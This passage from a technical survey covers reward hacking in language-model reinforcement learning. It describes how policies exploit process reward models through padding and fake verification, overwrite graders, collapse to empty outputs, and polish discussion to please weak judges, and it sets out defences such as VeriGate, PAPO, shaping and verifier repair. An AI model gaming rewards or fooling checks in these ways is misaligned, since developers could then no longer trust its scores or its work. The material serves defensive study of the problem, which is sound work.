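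The test on Qwen's PRM started from 107 correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the score was the mean of the step scores, the search found 44 harmful edits, affecting 17% of the problems, that raised the score by up to 0.294. Nearly all the most effective edits gave a plausible wrong answer followed by fluent sentences of "verification", which scored well and raised the mean. When the score was the lowest step score, only one harmful edit still raised it.

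The researchers first thought that the deceptive wording raised the score. They then repeated the search with plain edits, including padding without any mathematical content, and found 47 that raised it. All 47 used padding, and none of the edits that only corrupted the solution raised the score. The researchers then explained the increase by the padding diluting the average, rather than by persuasive language.

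Counting small gains can inflate the number of exploits. Requiring an edit to raise the score by more than 0.05 reduces the share of affected problems from 17% to 8%. On RLHFlow's PRM, hundreds of edits raised the score, but the largest gain was 0.005. On harder problems, 19 harmful edits still raised the score from Qwen's PRM under the minimum rule, but by at most 0.020, compared with up to 0.232 under the mean.

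The elaborate quality-diversity search was unnecessary at this scale. With the same number of attempts, it found exploits in 40% of the cells, while random edits and a plain run through the whole grid each found them in 48%. A developer with a short list of edits can try them all.

After any repair, the search for exploits has to be repeated, because a verifier may learn to reject the edits it was trained on but still accept new versions of them. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on the exploits they had found, then attacked it on 54 other problems. Edits raised the reward on 8 of the 54 problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repair used only padding exploits, so the result doesn't show whether the PRM would resist other kinds.

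### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual changes can also supply part of the training signal. *Counterfactual credit* removes or replaces one step of an attempt and measures how the outcome changes. A step that looks useful gets no credit if the attempt would have gone equally well without it.

The simplest counterfactual test deletes a step and replays the rest. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this with successful attempts at the household chores in ALFWorld. A step counts as necessary if the task fails without it, and as redundant otherwise. In one example, an agent had to fetch a knife, clean it and put it away. When the visit to the countertop was deleted, the agent could no longer pick up the knife, so every later step with the knife failed too. Four other actions had worked but contributed nothing to the task, so they received no credit.

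Deletion can mislead when two steps do the same job, because the attempt still succeeds if only one is deleted. *TrajEvolve* therefore leaves out the steps it has already found redundant when it tests the next one. The method also can't work on failed attempts, which normally still fail after a step is deleted. To locate the first mistake in a failed attempt, *TrajEvolve* trains a separate model on the labels from successful attempts.

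*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) introduces CVT-RL, a method that deletes steps from an agent's attempt, replaces steps or evidence, and alters the results that tools return. It checks that each change is valid, and a frozen policy then finishes the attempt. CVT-RL averaged a 78.9% success rate across question answering, household, science and web tasks, compared with 71.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same compute and 75.4% for a baseline with the same counterfactual information. The measured rate of reward hacking fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. Human auditors put the rate at 4.6% for CVT-RL and 8.1% for the baseline with the same information.

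*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of this work, describes the comparison more exactly. It trains agents that answer questions by searching for passages and reading them. At a selected decision, the trainer restores the saved state of the tools twice, once to try the action the agent chose and once to try an alternative. The same frozen policy finishes both attempts, and the credit is the chosen action's final score minus the alternative's. If the chosen search leads to success 60% of the time and the alternatives 45%, its average credit is +0.15.

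The trainer must pick the alternative using only what the agent knew before acting. If the trainer looked at the agent's action first, it could make a bad action look good by comparing it with a weak alternative.

Replaying every decision would take too much compute, so a small model predicts each decision's credit and the trainer replays a random sample to correct the predictions. If the prediction is $d$, the chance of a replay is $q$ and the replay gives a difference of $D$, a replayed decision receives

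$$d + \frac{D-d}{q}$$

and every other decision keeps $d$. With $d$ = 0.1, $q$ = 0.25 and $D$ = 1, the credit is 3.7 for a replayed decision and 0.1 otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1, which is right, but single values can be far too large. Meng and colleagues report that such corrections can dominate a batch.

They counted an answer as successful only if it was correct and came with all the supporting evidence. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, the success rates were:

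| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without replays | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Corrected counterfactual credit | 56.7% | 36.8% |

These averages come from eight random seeds. C3, an existing method that also replays alternatives, came within one point on both sets and was slightly ahead on a third.

Meng and colleagues also applied the two counterfactual tests to the trained agents. An agent's answer should stay the same when they reword the evidence or add something irrelevant, but change when they delete or alter a needed fact. In one case, they deleted the passage that gave a museum founder's birthplace. The comparison agent still named the town, while the agent trained with corrected credit replied that the evidence didn't give it. Overall, the agent trained with corrected credit responded properly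 to 92% of rewordings but only 69% of the edits that changed the meaning, compared with 64% for the comparison agent. Such tests can reveal a policy that reaches correct answers without using its evidence, which a check of the final answer would miss.

Counterfactual credit depends on the final score. If an exploit earns that score, the step containing it receives full credit because it did cause the reward. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, success on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, slightly below the rate for training on clean labels without replays.

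A small student project nevertheless found that counterfactual credit can reduce exploitation of a weak judge. Park, in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, trained teams of three language models to write programs together. A smaller model read their discussion and code and gave the reward without seeing the unit tests. Park compared three ways of dividing that reward:

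| Rule | Judge's score | Programs that passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent gets the team's score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The judge grades each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Each agent gets the change it caused in the score | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Park measured the change an agent caused by resampling that agent's contribution and keeping the others' fixed. A plausible explanation for the result is that the judge gave higher scores to polished discussion, and one agent's polish added little when the other two agents' contributions were already polished. The averages cover five seeds, but the project used one pair of models and only 50 test problems. The difference in gaps is about two and a half standard errors, while the difference in programs passed between the first and last rules is only about one and a half.

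### Faulty edits, cost and uncovered exploits

An edit that breaks a solution's reasoning can make a sound verifier look faulty. In *EST-PRM*, three annotators examined 500 edited solutions without knowing the PRM's scores. They judged that the edit had broken the reasoning in 3.6% of the solutions with added steps, 1.1% of those with confidence phrases and 11.3% of the reordered ones, usually because a step now used something that the solution hadn't yet defined. If a verifier correctly lowered the score of each broken solution by 0.5, reordering would appear to lower the average score by about 0.06. Shihab and colleagues removed the faulty edits they found, but the annotators had checked only a sample, so others probably remained.

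A language model that writes the edits may also miss the same errors as the verifier, particularly if it checks its own edits. People should therefore inspect a random sample of edits, including those that hardly changed the score.

A broken test can also look like a perfect result. Shihab and Afrin's search found no exploits on one Skywork PRM, but they excluded the result because their software couldn't read the PRM's scores and recorded them all as zero. Scoring a few obviously good and bad solutions first would reveal this kind of fault.

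The work required depends mostly on who or what makes the edits. Six edits to each of 200 current and 200 early outputs produce 2,400 copies to write, check and score, which is manageable at a few checkpoints but not at every training step. Renaming takes almost no compute and can't introduce an error when code does it correctly, so it could serve as a reward. Meng and colleagues' method for counterfactual credit used about twice the compute for the same amount of ordinary training data. It also works only where the trainer can restore the environment exactly, which isn't possible after an agent has sent an email or made a purchase.

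No list of edits covers every exploit, and a severe one can remain even when coverage is high. Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of every exploit, with the worst set to 1. After they had found and repaired the exploits in 82% of the cells, the worst remaining exploit had a severity of 0.95. This fell to 0.62 at 96% coverage and 0.15 at 99.8%.

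They proved that a limit on the worst exploit needs more than a count of cells. If every possible harmful edit lies within a distance $R$ of one that the developer has tested, the tested edits gain at most $\varepsilon$, and the gain can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no harmful edit can gain more than

$$\varepsilon + L\,R$$

For real text, nobody has a distance measure for which $L$ and $R$ are known. Two solutions that differ by one word may receive very different scores, and a policy may find a kind of edit that isn't on the developer's list.

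## Repairing the reward, the verifier or the training run

The right repair depends on which part of the run the measurements found at fault. A plateau without exploitation calls for different tasks, larger groups or a less strict checker. For an exploited run, a developer has four main options:

| Finding | Repair | In its favour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success has fallen from a peak | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Works at once | Lost training, and the reward is still faulty |
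| The answer checker is sound, but the policy exploits process scores | Change how process scores enter the reward | Needs few or no new labels | Less information from failed attempts |
| The verifier accepts wrong outputs of a recognisable kind | Repair the verifier | Removes the incentive | New examples, new tests and a restart |
| Nobody can describe the exploit, or repairs keep failing | Buy more trusted checks | Can work against unknown exploits | Oracle time throughout training |

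Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The gains below will probably vary in other runs.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A training run that collapses has often produced a good policy earlier. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with a language model's grade of its reasoning as the only reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% by step 300. The answers then grew much longer. Accuracy fell to 29.6% around step 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0. A comparison run rewarded for right answers peaked at 46.3%, only 2.3 points above the step-300 checkpoint.

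The collapsed policy had learned to switch to a different problem partway through its answer. On one number theory problem, all three sampled answers began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved it neatly. If the developer restarts training from step 300 with the same reward, the policy will probably learn to do this again.

The checkpoint with the highest success may not be the best place to restart if its policy already uses an exploit often, because the exploit is then more likely to spread. The developer should therefore also measure how common the exploit is at each checkpoint. Sometimes the exploit predates reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning,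 and their true reward collapsed. In such a case the developer has to remove the cheating examples and repeat the earlier training.

### Process scores when every attempt fails

If the answer checker is sound, the simplest repair is to drop the process reward model's scores and train only on outcome rewards, but the run then learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) proposes using the process scores only for those groups. The trainer uses only outcome rewards when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and makes no reward-driven update when every answer is right.

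In an all-wrong group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores. With $r_{i,k}$ for the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, which has $S_i$ steps,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over every step in the group. The tokens in step $j$ all receive the advantage $A_{i,j}$.

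Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Weighting the benchmarks equally gives these averages:

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of PRM scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% | – |
| VeriGate's step sums in every group | 21.7% | – |
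| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Adding the gate to the product of PRM scores raised the smaller model's average from 10.0% to 26.7%, which accounts for most of the improvement over the PRM-only run. VeriGate's gains over the answer check alone are 3.0 and 1.6 points. (The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains.) More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC benchmark. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 26.6% without a PRM.

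VeriGate carries a risk because it relies on the PRM when none of the model's answers is right, so there is no right answer to check the PRM's scores against. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the smaller model still got every answer wrong on 40% of the tasks in MATH and 78% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder dataset. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on problems like those in MATH but poorly on DAPO-MATH. Agrawal and colleagues report that the verifier reward stayed near zero under every method, including theirs, on a set of tasks chosen because the model had always failed them.

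They also prove that, as in ordinary GRPO, the advantages stay the same if every $c_{i,j}$ in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. That gives no protection when one attempt uses an exploit and the others don't. Suppose two failed attempts contain the same three steps, but the second begins with three restatements of the problem, and the PRM gives every step 0.8:

| Attempt | Advantage of each step |
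|---|---|
| Three steps | 0, −0.61, −1.22 |
| Three restatements, then the same steps | **+1.84, +1.22, +0.61**, 0, −0.61, −1.22 |

The restatements get all the positive advantages, because a step's sum grows with the number of steps after it. VeriGate therefore suits a PRM that has passed tests on padded and incomplete solutions. It is a poor choice when the policy has already learned to exploit that PRM on failed tasks.

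### Process scores among correct answers

PAPO, by contrast, uses process scores only to compare correct answers with one another. Like some of the trainers described earlier, it normalises outcome and process rewards separately and adds the two advantages. But it normalises process scores over the correct answers alone and gives wrong answers a process advantage of zero. If fewer than two answers are correct, every process advantage is zero. The process score is a single grade for the whole solution: 1 for sound reasoning, 0.5 for minor faults and 0 for serious ones.

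If two of four answers are right and their reasoning is graded 1 and 0.5, the outcome advantages are +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The two right answers also get process advantages of +1 and −1. The wrong answers get no process advantage, however persuasive their reasoning, so the four totals are +2, 0, −1 and −1.

VeriGate and PAPO take process information from different groups:

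| Group | Answer check alone | VeriGate | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | No signal | Process scores | No signal |
| Mixed | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome, plus process scores if two or more are right |
| All right | No signal | No signal | Process scores |

PAPO therefore suits a run whose reward has saturated because the policy solves most tasks. In Tan and colleagues' main comparison, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose to 69% with the answer check alone and stayed near 44% with PAPO. OlympiadBench accuracy peaked at 46.3% with the answer check alone and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090, while PAPO reached 51.3%. Multiplying the two rewards before a single normalisation gave 46.7%, and normalising the process grades over right and wrong answers together gave 49.6%.

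The extra signal has to carry information about quality. The researchers replaced the grades with other numbers and kept everything else the same:

| Process signal | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's grades, among correct answers | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random grades, among correct answers | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length, among correct answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
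| Length, over the whole group | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Applying a bad process signal only to correct answers prevented the collapse, but the policy still ended up worse than the one trained without a process signal. An exploitable judge can also do harm under PAPO, though more slowly.

The sum of the two normalised terms can rank a right answer below a wrong one. In a group of 16 with eight right answers, seven graded 1 and one graded 0.5, the right answer graded 0.5 gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. This can't happen in groups of eight, the size that Tan and colleagues used, though with six right answers the lowest-scoring one can be only 0.07 above the wrong answers. A developer who uses larger groups should reduce the weight on the process term.

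PAPO also needs a capable judge during training. The default judge ran on two GPUs, in addition to the eight used for training. A stronger judge raised accuracy to 54.7%, but it used eight GPUs and handled about 9.4 requests per second. At that rate, grading all 1,024 outputs of one training step takes nearly two minutes. Grading only the correct outputs takes less time.

PAPO and VeriGate both depend on the answer check. If it accepts a wrong answer, PAPO groups that answer with the correct ones, and VeriGate rewards it as if it were correct. Changing the process reward won't help when the policy is exploiting the answer check.

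### Potential-based shaping

The methods above restrict where process scores apply. *Potential-based shaping* instead changes the reward for each step, so that extra steps add no reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

Let $s_0$ be the task before any work and $s_t$ the partial solution after $t$ steps. A *potential* $\Phi(s)$ is a number that says how promising a partial solution is, such as its estimated chance of success. The step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns

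$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Language-model training usually sets it to 1. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is *telescoping*, and with $\gamma=1$ it gives the same protection against padding as the progress rewards described earlier.

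The remaining term, $\Phi(s_T)$, would still reward a persuasive ending, so the trainer sets the potential to zero when the attempt ends. In the earlier example, where the chance of success ran 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, this adds a last reward of −0.9 to the 0.6 already earned, for a total of −0.3. Every attempt at this task gets the same −0.3, whatever it contains, so the added reward can't change which policy is best.

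This holds even if the potential comes from a bad PRM, but it has conditions:

- The potential depends only on the partial solution, and the trainer uses the same value at the end of one step and the start of the next.
- The shaping reward and the training objective use the same discount factor.
- The potential is zero at the end of every attempt, including attempts that hit a length limit.
- The true outcome reward remains part of the total.

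Group normalisation keeps the property if the trainer first adds up the rewards of each attempt. Every total then contains the same −0.3, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean and doesn't change the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are the same as those from the outcome reward alone, so this kind of shaping is safe in GRPO but has no effect. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are still all zero.

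If the trainer normalises step rewards individually, they no longer telescope. Suppose the step rewards in a group have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A restatement with a reward of zero becomes (0 + 0.1)/0.4 = +0.25, and ten of them add 2.5 to the sum. If the mean is +0.1 instead, each restatement subtracts 0.25, and the policy gains by using fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues' policy exploited a positive baseline like this by putting its solutions into a single step.

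The guarantee therefore provides no way to learn from failed groups. To learn which failure came closest to success, the trainer must let the PRM's judgement affect the comparison between attempts, so errors in that judgement can affect the comparison too.

### Conditional rewards and exact step checks

Zhang and colleagues build a process reward from the probability of a fatal error. Their model estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ puts the solution beyond recovery, given that the earlier steps did not. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h_t)$. If three steps have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The rewards are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, which add up to the logarithm of 0.684.

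No step can receive a reward above zero, so padding never increases the total. The reward has the form of a shaping reward whose potential is the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. However, the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, and the runs without answer checks have no true reward to preserve. The policy maximises only the model's estimate of its success. One safe sentence with $h=0.02$ would total −0.02, compared with −0.38 for the full solution above, so stopping early could give a higher total.

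The reported run didn't end that way. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with several rewards. These are unweighted averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| Minimum step score | 42.2% |
| Conditional reward | 48.5% |
| Answer checks only | 43.7% |
| Conditional reward and answer checks | 49.7% |

Under the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while the policy wrote long, repetitive text and its accuracy fell. This did not happen under the conditional reward. The conditional reward's lead over answer checks alone is less certain, since nearly half of it comes from four extra problems solved on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Adding answer checks to the conditional reward lowered the score on that examination from 43.3% to 33.3%, which suggests that scores on such a small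 test can vary widely.

For some tasks, code can judge each step exactly. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used solvers for three puzzles to list the best moves at each position. A move on the list earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1. The policy proposes four moves from the same position, and the trainer compares the four.

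| Puzzle | Starting model | Outcome reward | Exact step checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The runs didn't use equal amounts of computation, but the gains are far larger than those from learned PRMs. The gains also depend on the checks being right. Randomly swapping the +1 and 0 for 20% of legal moves cut Sokoban success from 28.4% to 14.6%.

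Even with exact checks, some ways of combining the rewards can be exploited. In Sokoban, a player who steps away from the best path and back makes a "best move" on each return. If the trainer added up the rewards over a game, walking back and forth would increase the total. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by crediting each move only with its own reward, so a step away earns less than a better move from the same position. They don't claim that the best policy stays the same in general.

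Few tasks have a solver, but many contain pieces that code can check, such as an equation or a quotation. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) scores such pieces and caps the total process reward at 1, which limits how much reward a policy can gain by padding. On questions that require linking facts, accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary GRPO. Each check covers only one property. A true but irrelevant equation passes an arithmetic check, so a policy could learn to add material because it is easy to verify.

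### Repairing the verifier

When the verifier itself accepts wrong outputs, the usual repair is to train it on exploits that people or programs have found. Gupta and Joshi report the clearest test of this, from the study *AdvJudge-Zero*. The reward came from a judge that answered yes or no, and in five of ten runs on mathematics problems the policy collapsed, mostly by submitting empty outputs. The researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the eight collapses previously seen across two datasets no longer occurred.

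A few terrible runs inflated the first average, so the fall in the median, from 168 to 40, is probably closer to what a typical run would gain. A fresh search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges on 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The policy in these runs didn't find them, but a stronger policy or a longer run might. The study used only one pairing of policy and judge.

After this repair, the developer has to search for exploits again and keep the old ones in the training data. The same is true after Shihab and Afrin's repair for padding.

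Replacing a judge with a more accurate one is simpler but often gains little. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier far more accurate than a standard rule checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Replacing a very weak judge can help more. In a comparison they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

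A more reliable repair is to give the judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Human annotators listed the state-changing actions that each task requires, such as sending a message or booking a cab. Code compares the agent's actions with this list, requiring exact matches for fixed fields such as identifiers, and checks that the actions happened in the right order and on time. A language model judges only free text, with extra checks against hacking.

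| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Accepted attempts that succeeded | Successful attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Code and language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures come from 450 labelled attempts. When the language model was the only verifier, almost half the attempts it accepted were failures. The combined verifier makes far fewer errors that a policy could exploit, but people had to annotate the correct actions for 800 scenarios. The 450 attempts also don't show how well the combined verifier would work against a policy trained to exploit it.

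For programming tasks, the repair is usually a better test. A repair loop in Rajan's audit fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. However, Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference fix, so developers should run a new test on known correct solutions before using it.

### Buying trusted checks

A developer who can't describe the exploit can still get more reliable verdicts by rechecking some outputs with a slower test suite or a human reviewer. Accepted outputs should be rechecked first, because false acceptances cause most of the damage. If a training step has 1,024 outputs and the verifier accepts 30%, rechecking a random quarter of the accepted ones means about 77 checks per step. That is feasible for a slow test suite, but a person who needs five minutes for each check would take more than six hours per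 step, so human checks fit better at checkpoints.

Using an exact checker for the reward on occasional training steps can make task success rise late instead of plateauing, but the policy may keep the exploit and use it again later. Using several verifiers as the reward helps only if they don't share the flaw.

For mathematics, formal proof can supply some of the trusted checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a self-grading method that rewards the policy's majority answer only when a computer-checked proof supports it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 from training on the answer key. The check can still fail because a program must first translate the question and answer into formal language. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

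### When the visible exploit has gone

After a repair, a run can appear free of exploits because the policy no longer attempts them or because its attempts don't succeed yet. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the policy could overwrite the program that graded its code. Its early attempts failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later it tried again and succeeded. This *rebound* was most likely when ordinary solutions rarely earned a reward. On tasks that the policy can hardly solve, a period without exploits is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

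In the same study, the researchers tried to reduce the tendency to take shortcuts. They identified a direction in the model's internal activations associated with this tendency and, during training, lowered the advantage of outputs that scored high on it. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the share of outputs that involved cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. When the researchers suppressed the direction only while the trained model wrote its answers, 72.3% of outputs still involved cheating.

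Changing what training reinforced worked better than blocking the behaviour afterwards, but a quarter of the outputs still involved cheating. The method also needs access to the model's activations. The researchers tested it on only one kind of exploit, so the result does not show that a policy that stops using one exploit would also avoid a different one.

### A decision for one diverging run

Suppose a developer trains a policy on mathematics with groups of eight. Half the reward comes from an answer checker and half from the mean of a PRM's step scores. At each checkpoint the policy answers 500 held-out problems, and an independent check marks them:

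| Step | Mean reward | Mean process score | Accepted by the checker | Actually right | Failures that open with restatements | All-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 32% | 31% | 3% | 38% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 39% | 38% | 5% | 33% |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 37% | 36% | 40% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 30% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The reward rises throughout, while success falls by 9 points after step 200. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points even without pairing the results by problem, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The answer checker accepts few wrong answers at any stage, so the process score is the likely cause. The developer confirms this by deleting the restatements from 200 high-scoring failures, which lowers their average process score from 0.90 to 0.55.

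The developer stops the run and goes back to step 200. Success at step 300 was only 2 points lower, which could be noise, but by then 40% of the failures contained the exploit.

The run restarts with the answer checker as the only source of reward. VeriGate would be a bad choice because it would let the exploited PRM determine the reward in the one-third of groups where every answer is wrong. PAPO would stop rewarding the restatements in wrong answers but could still reward them in right ones. With the checker alone, groups without a right answer provide no training signal, so the developer samples more attempts at the hardest tasks.

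Meanwhile, the developer repairs the process score and tests it on correct solutions with and without added restatements, and on solutions that stop after one safe step. If neither adding restatements nor stopping early raises the score, the developer can use it again under PAPO's rule, starting with a short trial alongside a run that uses only the answer checker.

Before the restart, the developer also sets conditions for stopping the run again. The run ends if success falls 6 points below its best, or if restatements appear in more than 10% of failures. At each checkpoint, a person reviews 100 accepted answers. If all 100 are right, the share of wrong answers among all those accepted at that checkpoint is probably below 3%. These checks continue for at least 500 steps because, in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in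 a judge.

If the answer checker had accepted 55% of answers at step 400 when only 29% were right, the developer would have needed to repair the checker. The developer would still have gone back to a checkpoint where the exploit was rare, but would not have resumed training until the checker rejected the wrong answers it had been accepting and passed a new search for exploits.
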